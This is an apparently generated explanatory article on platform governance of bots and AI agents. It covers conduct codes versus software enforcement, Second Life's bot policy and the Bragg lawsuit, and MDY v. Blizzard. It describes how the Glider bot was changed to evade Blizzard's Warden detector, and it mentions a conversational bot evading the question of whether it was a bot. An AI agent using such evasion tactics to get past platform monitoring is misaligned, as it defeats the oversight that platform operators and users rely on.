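# How Platforms Govern AI Agents Through Written Rules and Software Enforcement

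## What a conduct code is and how software enforces it

People have long shared virtual worlds, online shops and social networks with software. Some of this software consists of bots, which are older, scripted programs that follow fixed instructions. More and more of it consists of agents in a fuller sense, which choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction. The platform developer, the company that builds and runs such an environment, can govern this software by writing a conduct code, a set of rules on behaviour that may appear in the terms of service, a licence or a separate policy. It can also build software that blocks what the rules forbid or helps to punish whoever breaks them.

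Suppose that advertisers fill a virtual world with bots that send the same message to every resident they can find. The developer first adds a rule to its conduct code that bots may not send bulk messages. The bots can still send them, and the developer learns of a breach only when residents complain. Its staff then check the logs and suspend the account. The suspension is a sanction, a response to a breach that has already happened. Some months later, the developer's programmers limit the server to delivering 500 messages a day from any one account, and it discards the rest. (Second Life has a limit of this general kind.) This limit is prevention, because it blocks the 501st message whether or not the bot's owner has read or agreed to the conduct code.

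The software limit and the written rule cover different cases because the limit replaces the word "bulk" with a number. A resident who invites 600 people to a concert exceeds the limit, though nobody would call her a spammer. An advertiser with twenty accounts can send 499 messages from each and stay under it. The written rule still forbids what he does, but somebody has to notice before it can be enforced, so a developer has good reason to keep both.

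### Software as a regulator

Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, argued that software regulates behaviour as law does. He summarised this as "code is law", where "code" means software and hardware, not a code of conduct. His main example was the internet's basic protocols, which pass data between networks regardless of what the data contain or who sent them. No legislature chose that design, yet it had the effect of a strong free-speech law. News from Bosnia or East Timor could flow out, and the German government had few means of stopping Nazi speech.

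Engineers can change such a design, and Lessig expected them to, above all by adding ways to establish who a user is. He contrasted a driver's licence, which discloses a name, an address and an age to anyone who needs only one of them, with a digital certificate that could prove a single fact, such as adulthood, without revealing the rest. The same choice arises with the identification of agents, meaning any method by which an agent declares, or a platform detects, that it is an agent and whose it is. A certificate could establish only that someone is accountable for the agent, or it could include that person's whole profile. Whoever designs the certificate decides how much privacy the user keeps. The essay's political point was that private programmers will make such choices if public institutions don't.

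Lessig treated software as a kind of architecture, like a locked door. *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) argues that the comparison is only partly right. Like a door, software is automated and immediate, so it prevents an act instead of punishing it afterwards. A calculator that doesn't accept letters, for example, makes a fine for entering them unnecessary. But software is also plastic, meaning that a programmer can impose any condition she can describe precisely. She could write a virtual vending machine that serves only customers who have never shaken another vending machine, which no architect could build. Once the program is written, applying it to one more case costs almost nothing.

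### Prevention and sanction

Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which many agents act in one shared environment, make much the same distinction. They call a rule of conduct a norm. Regimentation makes violating a norm impossible, while enforcement, in their usage, leaves violation possible and attaches consequences to it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes this using a transition system, a model made of states and the steps between them, in which each path is a course of action the agents might follow over time. Regimentation makes the paths that violate the norm inaccessible, while sanctioning leaves them open and discourages agents from taking them.

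Researchers use these terms differently. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, use "enforcement" for preventing violations and "compliance" for checking afterwards, which nearly reverses the other usage. The terms "prevention" and "sanction" avoid this confusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) also lists meta-governance, which means revising norms after a failure. The developer in the example did this when it replaced a word with a number.

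Prevention is probably the better tool for a message limit, but *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, names two drawbacks. Prevention works only if someone can build the barrier, and it leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver breaking the speed limit in an emergency. Likewise, a server that enforces a 500-message limit will drop a resident's 501st message even if she is trying to warn the whole world of a fraud.

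A sanction punishes a breach but leaves every agent able to commit one. Kampik and colleagues describe "norm-aware" agents, which may weigh a norm against their own goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. In the simplest case, let *g* be the gain from a breach, *p* the chance that the developer detects and punishes it, and *s* the cost of the punishment. An agent that cares about nothing else breaks the rule whenever *g* > *p* × *s*. If a bulk mailing earns $40, the developer catches one in five, and a suspension costs the sender $100, the expected penalty is $20, so the mailing is still profitable. The developer can catch more senders or punish them more severely. But if suspended senders can open new accounts for free, *s* is close to zero, and even catching every breach would do little to deter them.

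A scripted bot does none of this weighing. It is norm-unaware, so a sanction can change its behaviour only if the owner rewrites the script. Agents built on language models, by contrast, can receive norms directly as text. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), their norms sit in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) and in the model's training, so control relies more on guidance beforehand than on punishment. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) combines the two. Each agent receives the norms in its prompt, other agents can report it, and an agent removed after a report earns nothing from then on.

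A platform can sanction a breach only if it detects it. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives an example with three robots in a building of six offices. The norm forbids a robot to enter an office that another robot occupies, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. In the first step, one robot leaves office A for an empty office, in view of a camera. The other two take corridors without cameras and enter A while it still counts as occupied. The monitor therefore detects only the lawful move. The paper proposes reconstructing the missing actions. When a camera later records a robot leaving A, the monitor can infer that the robot entered A a step earlier and so broke the norm. In the paper's tests, such inferences significantly increased the number of detected violations. Platforms have the same problem whenever part of the conduct takes place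 elsewhere, as when two traders settle a price by email and use the platform only to exchange the goods.

### What each can express

*Technical Rules and Legal Rules in Online Virtual Worlds* (Čyras and Lachmayer, 2010) sorts rules by whether anyone can break them. A technical rule keeps people off the grass with a fence, while a legal rule leaves the grass open and threatens a penalty for walking on it. A cash machine applies a technical rule when it gives no money without the PIN. The requirement to have a train ticket is a legal rule, because anyone can board without one and risk being caught by an inspector. Čyras and Lachmayer were working on an EU-funded virtual world, VirtualLife, and had to decide which of its laws to build into the software.

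Software enforces a rule well when the rule already consists of quantities and permissions, such as how many messages a user may send, how old an account must be, or which group of friends may open the door of a virtual house. A ban on indecent content is difficult to enforce this way because, as Čyras and Lachmayer observe, a naked body on the screen may be a statue in a virtual museum. Bans on harassment and deception are harder still. Three identical messages to one person may be abuse or a reminder about the rent, and whether a false claim about a product is deceptive depends on what the seller knew.

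Lawyers describe this as the difference between a rule, which settles cases in advance, and a standard, which requires someone to weigh each case. Grimmelmann argues that software can apply only rules. The programmer fixes the response to every input in advance, so only the facts she anticipated can affect the outcome. A court can hear an excuse only after the program has acted.

He was writing long before language models. A developer can now have a model read each message and block whatever it rates as harassment, without a programmer having to define the word. This weakens the argument considerably but does not refute it. The model's ratings are estimates, so it will block some innocent messages and let through some abusive ones. A ban on harassment can therefore still be broken, unlike the limit of 500. Someone also has to hear appeals. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* formally defines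 an "oracle", a function that returns 1 if an agent's record violates the norms and 0 if it does not. A programmer can write that function in one line for a message limit, but writing it is most of the difficulty in enforcing "do not post toxic content", one of the paper's example norms.

Software can also punish breaches. VirtualLife's designers planned "energy rules" that would automatically deduct points from the offender for every breach. As with any sanction, the act remains possible, but *p* in the inequality above is now 1. Like prevention, automatic punishment suits countable breaches, because the program must still recognise the offence.

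### Whom the contract binds

Four parties are involved when an agent enters somebody else's platform. If a shopper asks an AI assistant to buy running shoes from an online store, the store is the platform developer and the assistant is the agent. The company that built the assistant and offers it to the public is the agent provider. The shopper is the user, the person or firm the agent acts for.

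The conduct code normally takes effect through a contract between the store and the shopper. *Regulating Virtual Realms Optimally* (Kunze, 2008) describes the usual form in virtual worlds as an agreement between user and developer that the user typically has to accept before entering. The agent cannot be a party to the contract because it is not a legal person, so it cannot own money, owe damages or answer a lawsuit. If it clicks "I agree", a court would have to decide whether the click binds someone else, normally the shopper whose account it uses. When the store closes the account, the shopper bears the loss.

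The provider's position is less clear because it may never have accepted the store's terms. A developer that objects to the provider, and not just to one shopper, needs either proof that the provider accepted the terms or a law that does not depend on a contract. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that penalises intentional access to a computer without authorization.

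Control over an agent's workings also depends on where the agent comes from. Kampik and colleagues distinguish between agents that an application's designer builds and agents that enter while the application is running. A developer can rewrite the instructions of its own agents. For an outside agent, the developer can publish rules that the agent may or may not read, put up barriers, and act against its user's account.

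### Can contracts and code govern a community?

Fairfield's *Anti-social Contracts* (2008) makes a broader criticism that also starts from the fact that a contract binds only those who sign it. The paper argues that virtual worlds, like any community, need background rules such as property and tort (the law of civil wrongs), which protect everyone against everyone else without prior dealings. Providing this protection through contracts between residents is impractical. A world of 10,000 residents has almost 50 million pairs, and no one has time to negotiate with every other resident, especially while people keep arriving and leaving. Companies instead make one agreement with each resident, but then the residents owe their duties to the company and not to one another. If a bot harasses a resident, the conduct code plainly forbids it, but she usually cannot enforce the code against the bot's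 owner and can only ask the company to act.

Fairfield proposes that courts extend the ordinary common law to these worlds, case by case. Other countries had already gone beyond contract law. South Korean police received some 22,000 complaints about online gaming in the first half of 2003, and a Chinese court ordered a game company to restore the virtual goods a player had lost to a hacker.

How much this criticism matters in practice depends on whether the company acts when someone asks. Risch (2009), in *Virtual Rule of Law*, tested virtual worlds against ten criteria for the rule of law, including that rules be public, comprehensible and consistently enforced. He is less critical of contracts than Fairfield is. He thought agreements and software could in theory meet all ten criteria, and expected less of community norms or imported real-world law. In practice, he found that both agreements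 and software fell short. Second Life's terms allowed the company to close an account for a lack of "tolerance" or "respect", but gave no usable definition of either. Customer-service staff had more complaints than they could handle and chose which to pursue. Agreements seldom set graded penalties, so the company's main threat was closing the account, which it had little wish to do to a paying customer. Such discretion also invites abuse. The operator of The Sims Online, another virtual world, expelled the writer Peter Ludlow for a technical breach of its terms, but many people believed the real reason was the newspaper blog he published about that world.

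Software treats every account alike, but Risch notes that its rules are often hidden and may be arbitrary or unstable. A resident whose message fails to arrive cannot tell whether she has reached a limit, hit a bug or lost a privilege. Developers have a good reason to keep limits secret, because an advertiser who knows that the limit is 500 messages will stay just below it by sending 499. Grimmelmann adds that some programs apply rules that nobody could publish because nobody can state them. His example is Deep Blue, a chess computer whose programmers could not predict its moves.

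A program perfectly enforces only the condition it tests, as the case of the advertiser with twenty accounts shows, so Risch's description of software as "perfectly enforced" claims too much. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) more carefully defines control by code as measures that rule out violations or make them unfeasibly difficult. Much of what platforms call blocking only makes violations unfeasibly difficult, and what is unfeasible for a scripted bot may be feasible for a more capable agent.

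Defenders of the arrangement can reply that users are free to leave. If a developer announces its penalties, people who dislike them can avoid that world, and the risk of losing customers restrains the developer. Second Life provides some evidence for this. When it began to tax virtual property, residents staged protests through their avatars, the figures that represent them on screen, and Risch reports that the company gave way. Uniform terms also cost little to administer, whereas a developer that had to bargain with each user could never launch. This answers part of Fairfield's case, because a company can give everyone the same new rule overnight, while a common law of virtual worlds would take years of lawsuits.

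Leaving a platform is harder than it looks, however. Kunze points to lock-in, since a player who abandons World of Warcraft loses the weapons, money and friends she has gathered there, and to network effects, since a world with many people in it is more valuable to each of them than an empty rival with better terms. Agents add a further difficulty. The user can leave if another shop stocks the shoes, but the agent provider has much less choice, because people want an assistant that works where they already shop and talk.

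## Second Life's bot policy and the Bragg lawsuit

Second Life is a virtual world that the Californian company Linden Lab (formally Linden Research, Inc.) opened in 2003. It has no quests or levels. Residents build things, sell them for a currency that converts into US dollars, and buy or rent virtual land. The land is divided into regions, and a resident may own a parcel within a region or hold one or more whole regions as an estate. Linden Lab owns a large area called the Mainland.

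Many bots in Second Life do useful work. *Revisions to the policy on scripted agents*, a proposal by the resident Bumping Pixels on Linden Lab's feedback site, mentions bots that greet visitors, send invitations to private groups, issue moderation warnings and manage support tickets. Linden Lab therefore allows bots and regulates what they do through a separate conduct code, the Scripted Agent Policy. Its latest known revision dates from March 2023.

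### What counts as a bot

Linden Lab's *Scripted Agent Policy* applies to any script or program that automates access to Second Life through the interfaces made for the Viewer, the program people use to enter the world. Such a bot has an avatar like anyone else's. The policy applies regardless of how the program decides what to do, so it covers both a script that repeats one greeting and a language model that chats with visitors, as long as they connect through those interfaces. It does not cover a vending machine inside the world, because the machine's script never logs in as a resident.

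Linden Lab handles breaches of every rule in much the same way. A resident who notices a possible breach files an abuse report in the category "Disturbing the Peace". The company's Governance team investigates and may suspend or close the account, and the owner can appeal to Linden Lab. The company describes residents' reports as crucial to this system of sanctions. Software prevents breaches at only a few points.

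### Visitor counts and the duty to declare

The duty to declare a bot grew out of a dispute about traffic, a score that Second Life calculates for every parcel by adding up the minutes all visitors spent there the day before. Search results took the score into account, so shopkeepers gained by having avatars stand around. Twenty bots that stay all day add 28,800 minutes, as much as 960 customers who each stay for half an hour. Some owners also paid human residents a trivial sum to sit idle, which residents called camping. Engadget's *Peering inside how many bots* (2008) estimated that there were around 10,000 bots and campers. It based the estimate on system failures, when people log out in large numbers and can't log back in, leaving mostly avatars with nobody at the keyboard online.

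In April 2009 Linden Lab announced that it would punish the people who benefited from inflated traffic, not the bots. Nino (2009), in *Linden Lab to take action against Second Life SEO bots*, thought this was sensible. An operator could replace a banned bot within minutes, and Linden Lab could not always connect a bot to its operator. Landowners have more to lose, so they are easier to deter. Nino also noted that someone could abuse the rule by sending bots to another person's land to get the owner punished.

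The rule did not immediately rid shops of bots. In June, Engadget's *Second Life traffic gaming* (2009) described a row of 53 camping avatars in a single store. The one that eventually answered was a bot, and its operator was running 70 of them. Bots also offered shops an advantage that a rule about traffic scores does not remove. Avatars appear as green dots on the map, and some residents head for wherever the dots are thickest. One operator had told Nino that this attracted customers far better than search rankings did.

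Linden Lab had also promised to let operators declare their bots, which would remove them from the traffic calculation. The account setting arrived later in 2009, but Nino, in *Second Life users can flag accounts as bots, to no effect*, found that it did not yet change anything. Linden Lab threatened to discipline the owner of an undeclared bot that caused trouble, but declaring the bot did not prevent discipline. Teachers and site staff were among those who most wanted the setting, because they hoped to keep their own hours out of their visitor figures.

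Owners must now declare any account "primarily operating" as a scripted agent. The word "primarily" makes it somewhat unclear whether the rule covers an account that a person uses in the evening and a script uses overnight. The owner declares the account once, on a web page, and the declaration applies throughout Second Life. Peter Stindberg, a resident, pointed out in a discussion of *Add HTTP Access to Scripted Agent Detection* that scripts inside the world can already read it. Software can therefore act on a declaration, for example by leaving the bot's minutes out of the traffic score. If the owner doesn't declare the bot, enforcing both the duty to declare and the ban on inflating traffic depends on someone reporting it.

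### Messages and land

All of a user's bots combined may send at most 5,000 messages in a calendar day. Chat, instant messages, group notices, invitations and offers of goods all count. Group messages count once for each recipient, so a single notice to a group of 6,000 breaks the limit.

The shared limit, however, is harder to build into software. A server can easily count what one account sends, but to add up the messages from twenty accounts, it needs a record that they belong to the same person. The policy describes no mechanism that would stop message 5,001, though it mentions software that slows down search requests and forbids using many bots to get around it. A recipient who reports a bot for spamming has seen only her own messages, so Linden Lab has to count the total. Bumping Pixels proposed identifying bots with the same owner by tying every bot to a human-operated "botmaster"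 account with payment details on file. A bot without a botmaster would be unable to log in, and anyone who met a bot could look up who was responsible for it.

The ban on land bots came in January 2014, according to modemworld.me (2014), a blog about Second Life. These bots looked for parcels on sale below the market price and bought them automatically. Residents who commented on the change described people who had tried to sell a parcel to a friend for a token sum and lost it to a land bot within seconds. One had lost half a region this way because the system was lagging. Another resident objected to the ban, saying that land bots were about the only quick buyers left for somebody who needed cash.

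Linden Lab banned software that removes "the human interaction required to purchase" a parcel on the Mainland. The ban does not cover private estates, and, as one commenter noticed, it still allows a bot to find bargains for its owner to buy by hand. Enforcement again starts with a report. The seller who reports a sale knows only that a stranger bought the parcel very fast, so investigators must work out whether a person or a bot made the purchase.

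### Privacy and the control of March 2023

Residents can choose who may contact them, who can see whether they are online or where they are, and whether their profiles appear on the public web. The software prevents access that these settings don't allow, and the policy forbids bots to circumvent them. But a bot can also collect openly visible information and store it elsewhere, where Linden Lab's software can't control it. For such collection, the policy refers to privacy laws, including the European GDPR and its Californian counterpart. Linden Lab reserves the right to demand an explanation from whoever holds the data, require changes to the collection method, and remove the bots.

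The most recent addition is a setting named *deny_bots*, which Linden Lab gave estate owners on March 28, 2023. modemworld.me's *Scripted Agent Access control for Second Life regions* (2023) traces it to growing concern about this kind of data collection by bots across the whole of Second Life, most recently by those of a system called BonnieBots. According to Linden Lab's announcement, *New Feature*, an estate that turns the setting on refuses entry to every declared bot except those on its list of allowed visitors and those that help manage the estate. If the setting is off, a bot may enter wherever any other avatar may.

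The server does not examine how an avatar behaves. It only checks whether the account's owner has declared it to be a bot. An undeclared bot therefore walks in, and the estate owner is back to filing an abuse report. The control also changed the incentive to declare. Before it, a declaration cost the operator of a data-gathering bot almost nothing, whereas now it costs him access to every estate that has turned the setting on. If he stays silent he keeps his access and risks suspension, and the more estates use the control, the more his silence is worth. (Online shops have the same difficulty with shopping agents.)

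Linden Lab does have some ways to act against undeclared bots. A resident in the discussion of *Parcel Permissions to disallow bots* wrote that the company looks into reported accounts and can apply the bot flag itself. Another, in *Add option in estate settings for allowing ConvAI bots but not Scripted*, wrote that operators who fail to declare a bot lose their main accounts along with it. If so, the penalty is much heavier than the loss of a free account. Both claims come from residents, though, and the published policy mentions only suspension or termination of "your account".

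A lapse in 2025 showed that the *deny_bots* setting keeps out declared bots but not undeclared ones. Linden Homes, a residential estate that Linden Lab runs itself, bans bots in its covenant and had also used *deny_bots* since March 2023. On September 11, 2025, the setting apparently went off. Lou Netizen reported in *Estate setting "deny_bots" disabled for Belliseria/"Linden Homes 2"* that declared bots were now roaming the estate, where before there had been only undeclared ones. Linden Lab later restored the setting. This is one resident's data, without published counts, but it fits the setting's design. The covenant still banned bots during the lapse, yet it did not keep out even operators who declared theirs, perhaps because a bot that tours thousands of regions goes wherever the server lets it and its operator never reads the covenants.

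The control has other gaps. It applies to whole estates, so the owner of a single parcel cannot use it, and a bot just outside her boundary can gather the same information anyway. Residents disagree about whether the list of exceptions works. One tested it on her own region and found that an allowed bot still could not enter, contrary to the announcement. Conversational characters have made it less clear who must declare a bot. A complaint titled *Scripted Agents* describes some that have names like those of ordinary residents and no bot flag. When asked whether it was a bot, one replied that it was busy talking to someone else. The policy also has not settled what data a bot may collect. According to modemworld.me's *2026 week #26* (2026), residents were still asking Linden Lab staff at meetings in June 2026 whether they could use bots to survey terrain for 3D maps.

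### Detecting the bots that nobody declared

Instead of relying on declaration, a platform can try to recognise bots by their behaviour. Linden Lab tried this early on by disconnecting any avatar that had not moved for 15 minutes, but bots got around the rule by taking short walks. Varvello and Voelker (2010) tested a more elaborate method in *Second Life*, using data from the summer of 2008, before the bot flag existed. They sent a crawler, itself a bot, into a popular region called Japan Resort for ten days. It logged the position of every avatar about every 90 seconds and recorded 3,291 different avatars. In an earlier study, Linden Lab had blocked the crawler's internet address after three days. This time the researchers had a home router reconnect whenever they needed a new address, which suggests that such blocks are easy to evade.

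They assumed that people have friends and bots do not. Two avatars count as in contact when they are within five metres of each other. The strength of the tie from avatar *i* to avatar *j* is

*w*(*i*, *j*) = time *i* spends in contact with *j* ÷ total time *i* is online.

If Ana is online for ten hours and spends one of them beside Ben, her tie to him is 0.1. If Ben is online for only two hours, his tie to her is 0.5. Most avatars had met between one and 30 others, but a few were online for about 90% of the period and had very weak ties to nearly 300 others.

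When two avatars meet, the method searches for a chain of acquaintances connecting them in which every tie exceeds a threshold in both directions. If it finds one, as it would for two strangers with a close friend in common, it labels the meeting human-to-human. If every chain contains a weak tie, it labels the meeting human-to-bot. If no chain exists, as with a newcomer, it delays the label. An avatar becomes a suspected bot once at least 30% of its meetings are labeled human-to-bot. By this measure, 4–7% of the avatars the crawler saw were bots, or roughly 130 to 230.

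Nobody knew which avatars were bots, so Varvello and Voelker could not calculate how often the method was wrong. They could check it only against the crawler, and it labelled about 90% of the crawler's meetings human-to-bot. A human shop assistant who greets hundreds of customers and befriends none might also be labelled a bot, while a bot that spent its time with the same few residents would be labelled human. The paper extends its estimate to all of Second Life, but one unusually busy region is weak evidence for that. The estimate is still useful as a historical figure because it suggests that bots were a small minority of the avatars even where crowds gathered. Bots were also hard to identify, and Linden Lab was then reviewing residents' reports by hand, which could take several days.

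### Bragg v. Linden Research

Linden Lab's terms of service give it the power to close an account. The best-known lawsuit over those terms, brought by a Pennsylvania lawyer named Marc Bragg, did not involve a bot. Bragg joined Second Life in 2005, bought parcels of land, and made digital fireworks that he sold to other residents. Linden Lab's chief executive, Philip Rosedale, had promoted ownership of virtual land in press releases and interviews, which Bragg claimed had persuaded him to invest.

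Linden Lab auctioned new regions through a main page that linked each listing to a page where residents could bid. The company maintained in court papers, reported by the legal blog Virtually Blind, that this was the only authorized way to bid and that the opening bid was at least $1,000. Bragg apparently bypassed the list by typing the numbers of regions not yet on it into the web address of an auction page (Duranske, 2007, *Bragg v. Linden Lab Update*). On April 30, 2006, he won a region called Taesot for $300, and Linden Lab sent him a congratulatory message that looked automated. Just over two hours later, an employee wrote that the purchase seemed to result from an "exploit" and that the company would take back the land and refund the money. Linden Lab then froze his account, which also held his other land, goods and currency.

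The auction software had accepted the bid, so the company relied on its written terms to undo what the software had allowed. Bragg sued in October 2006. *Virtual Worlds, Real Litigation* (Parloff, 2007) reports that Bragg valued the virtual property at $6,000 and claimed about $2,000 more in currency. Linden Lab replied that he had agreed to settle any dispute by arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court. The terms called for three arbitrators to decide the case in San Francisco under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce.

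In *Bragg v. Linden Research, Inc.* (Robreno, 2007), decided on May 30, 2007, a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to enforce that clause because it was unconscionable. California law, which governed the question, applies a two-part test. A court first looks for procedural unconscionability in how the contract was made, such as unequal bargaining power or surprise at hidden terms. It also looks for substantive unconscionability, meaning terms so harsh or one-sided that they "shock the conscience". The court must find both, but on a sliding scale, so a very one-sided term requires less evidence of unfair bargaining.

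On the procedural part, Robreno found that Bragg could only accept the terms or stay out. Bragg's legal training made little difference because he could not negotiate. He also could not easily go elsewhere, since Second Life was the first and only virtual world to grant participants property rights in land. The arbitration clause was hard to notice because it began on the fourteenth line of a long paragraph headed "General Provisions". Linden Lab also had not supplied the arbitration rules or the likely costs.

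In the substantive part of his analysis, Robreno noted that Linden Lab could close an account for any reason or none, keep the money in it on mere suspicion of fraud, and change the terms by posting a new version. The customer's only recourse was to begin arbitration, after losing access to everything in dispute. Robreno calculated that arbitration would cost $17,250, made up of the chamber's $2,625 charge and $4,875 for each of three arbitrators, and Bragg would have to advance half. Even by Linden Lab's estimate, he would have to pay $3,750 at the outset, far more than the cost of filing a lawsuit. Customers all over the country would have to travel to the company's home city over small sums. Because the proceedings were confidential, Linden Lab would learn from each case, but new customers would have no access to earlier ones.

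Linden Lab presented no evidence that its business required such terms, but it offered to drop the three-arbitrator requirement, advance the initial fees and move the hearing to Philadelphia. The law allowed the judge to strike out the offending parts of the clause and enforce the rest. He declined because the defects ran through the whole clause and he would have had to rewrite it for the company that drafted it.

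The lawsuit could now go ahead, and Linden Lab filed six counterclaims, including one for breach of contract and one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The company produced chat logs in which, by its account, Bragg and other residents agreed to keep prices low and the method quiet. Bragg replied that anyone could open the pages without a password and that others had bought regions for as little as $1 before him. Duranske warned readers that each side's filings showed it in the best light. The court never decided which side was right, because the parties settled on confidential terms in October 2007, about two months before the expected trial (Duranske, 2007, *Bragg v. Linden Lab*). Linden Lab restored Bragg's account. Within two weeks, Bragg was collecting evidence for a possible lawsuit against the users of land bots. Duranske (2007), in *Bragg Agitates for Class Action Lawsuit Against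 Second Life Landbot Users*, noted the irony, since land bots also bought underpriced land. Linden Lab did not ban land bots for another six years.

### What the ruling left untouched

Robreno ruled on where the dispute could be heard, but the parties settled before any ruling on the merits. *Linden Lab settles Bragg lawsuit* (2007), a post on a game designer's blog, complained that the industry had again avoided the question of who owns virtual property. No court decided whether typing an unlisted address broke the terms of service or counted as unauthorized access under the anti-hacking law.

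The ruling also left intact Linden Lab's power to make rules of conduct and close accounts. The arbitration clause was the only term the judge refused to enforce. One sentence of the opinion describes the terms of service in general as substantively unconscionable, but the judge examined the power to suspend accounts only as part of his case against the arbitration clause. He objected to letting the company seize first and then making the customer pay heavily to complain. A company that kept the same power over accounts but offered a cheap, neutral hearing nearby would answer most of that objection.

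A commenter on Duranske's blog, writing as Ashcroft, thought both sides' claims should fail. In his view, Linden Lab's should fail because opening a public web page could not be a legal wrong, and Bragg's because he had freely agreed that the company could suspend him and nobody needs to use Second Life. This defense of the power to suspend is fair for a resident who loses only a pastime. It is weaker for someone who bought land there relying on the company's promises of ownership, as Bragg said he had. The court did not get as far as weighing those promises against the terms.

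Tseng's *Governing Virtual Worlds* (2011), a law student's note, called Bragg the major case on whether virtual world agreements are enforceable. The case had little influence as a precedent, however, and similar disputes continued. In 2010 a group of residents brought a class action after Linden Lab closed their accounts and seized their land and currency. They hired Bragg's former lawyer (modemworld.me, *Evans et al vs Linden Lab L43 million settlement*, 2013), and their case also ended in a settlement. Eligible residents could claim two Linden dollars for each square metre of land and 15 US dollars per account for their other goods, according to modemworld.me's *Evans et al vs Linden Lab Judge Ryu OKs revised settlement* (2013).

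## World of Warcraft and the Glider bot lawsuit

Linden Lab closed the account of Marc Bragg, a resident who had accepted its terms. Blizzard Entertainment, the company behind the online game World of Warcraft, faced a company that sold a bot to the game's players. Blizzard could close the players' accounts, but the seller could always find new customers, so Blizzard also needed a legal claim against the seller. An American appeals court eventually accepted a claim based on the software Blizzard had built to detect bots, because the written ban on bots did not by itself make selling them unlawful.

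World of Warcraft opened in November 2004. Players guided characters through 70 levels by completing quests and fighting monsters, and collected currency, weapons and armour. The game had ten million subscribers, according to Judge Consuelo Callahan's opinion in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Players installed a program called the game client on their computers and paid a subscription to connect it to Blizzard's servers. They had to accept a licence for the client and terms of use for the online service. Anyone who refused either could return the client for a refund.

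### Glider and Warden

Michael Donnelly, a programmer who played the game, wrote a bot called Glider in March 2005 for his own use. Glider moved the mouse and pressed keys. The player entered details about the character, set where and when it should fight, and could then leave the computer while the character gathered experience and loot. Glider did not copy or alter Blizzard's software, and its users still had to pay for their subscriptions. In the summer of 2005 Donnelly began selling it through his company, MDY Industries, for $15 to $25 a licence. This put MDY in the position of an agent provider, with the players as its users.

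Before he started selling Glider, Donnelly read Blizzard's licence and one of its policies and concluded that neither forbade bots. The terms of use at the time banned "cheats" and "unauthorized third-party software", which may or may not have covered Glider. Blizzard named bots in the terms only after sales had begun. Under the later version, which the court examined, players could not "create or use cheats, bots, 'mods,' and/or hacks". It also banned outside software that collects information from the game.

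In September 2005 Blizzard launched Warden, a detection program with two parts. One part scans the memory of the player's computer before the player connects and refuses the connection if it finds a bot. The other runs from time to time during play. It has the computer report portions of the game code in its memory, checks them for patterns associated with known bots, and disconnects the player if it finds any. Warden has to look for bots on the player's own computer, presumably because a key pressed by Glider looks much the same to the server as one pressed by a person. Besides preventing bots from connecting, Blizzard used Warden's findings to sanction players, and it immediately banned most Glider users.

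MDY changed Glider so that it loaded only after the first scan had finished. It also introduced Glider Elite, a subscription that offered extra protection from detection for five dollars a month. From then on, Warden detected Glider only occasionally. In the inequality *g* > *p* × *s*, Warden had raised *p*, the chance of catching a player who broke the rule, and MDY's changes lowered it again.

Donnelly described the strategy in an email in November 2005. Blizzard had a limited number of people to develop and test its software, and it did not want to ban innocent customers or cause crashes for them, so MDY would make every change to the detection code time-consuming and risky. Any sanction that relies on automatic detection has this weakness, because the bot's maker only has to keep the bot close enough to ordinary behaviour that stricter detection would produce false accusations, which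 the developer has to avoid.

By September 2008 MDY had sold 120,000 licences for $3.5 million, or about $29 each. Blizzard claimed it had received 465,000 complaints about bots between December 2004 and March 2008 and was spending $940,000 a year responding to them, or about $7 per complaint. Only several thousand of the complaints named Glider, although both sides agreed that it was the bot players used most. Players probably can't tell which program is running a bot they meet. Blizzard also presented evidence that it may have lost subscription fees, because Glider users reached the highest levels in fewer weeks than other players.

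In October 2006 Blizzard's lawyer visited Donnelly at home and threatened to sue unless MDY stopped selling Glider and handed over all its profits. MDY went to court first and asked a federal judge in Arizona to declare its sales lawful. It lost on most points. In April 2009 the judge barred MDY from distributing Glider and ordered MDY and Donnelly to pay $6.5 million, an amount the parties had agreed on in case of liability. MDY appealed.

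### Why using the bot did not infringe copyright

Blizzard argued that Glider users infringed its copyright and that MDY was liable for encouraging and profiting from that infringement. The copyright claim against MDY would fail if the players had not infringed.

The infringement argument relies on how computers run programs. Whenever someone plays, the computer copies the game client into its memory (RAM). Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, so this copy needs a legal basis. People who own their copy of a program have one, because American law lets them make any copy that is an essential step in running it. Callahan held that World of Warcraft players do not own their copies. Blizzard's agreement calls the transaction a licence, restricts transfers, and limits how players may use the software. Under an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling, these three features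 make the customer a licensee, who may copy the program only as the licence allows.

Callahan then had to decide whether the licence still covered players who broke the ban on bots. That depended on whether the ban was a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission to copy, so a licensee who copies beyond that limit infringes copyright. A covenant is a promise, and a licensee who breaks it breaches the contract, but the copying remains lawful unless the owner ends the licence.

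Callahan first read the terms under Delaware law, which Blizzard had chosen to govern them. Delaware courts prefer to read ambiguous terms as promises, or covenants, rather than conditions where they can, because a party who fails to meet a condition can lose everything the contract gave him. The ban on bots appeared under the heading "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", but nothing in the text made the licence depend on obeying it, so Callahan classified it as a covenant.

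Federal copyright law led Callahan to the same result. Breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the forbidden act involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. In an example Callahan took from an earlier case, a licence lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids her to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but making one copy and reading the ending would only break the contract, because copyright does not include a right to control reading. Blizzard's terms contained both kinds of restriction. A player who made an unauthorized adaptation of the game would infringe copyright, while one who harassed others with messages would not. Using Glider did not infringe copyright either, since Glider neither copied nor altered the game.

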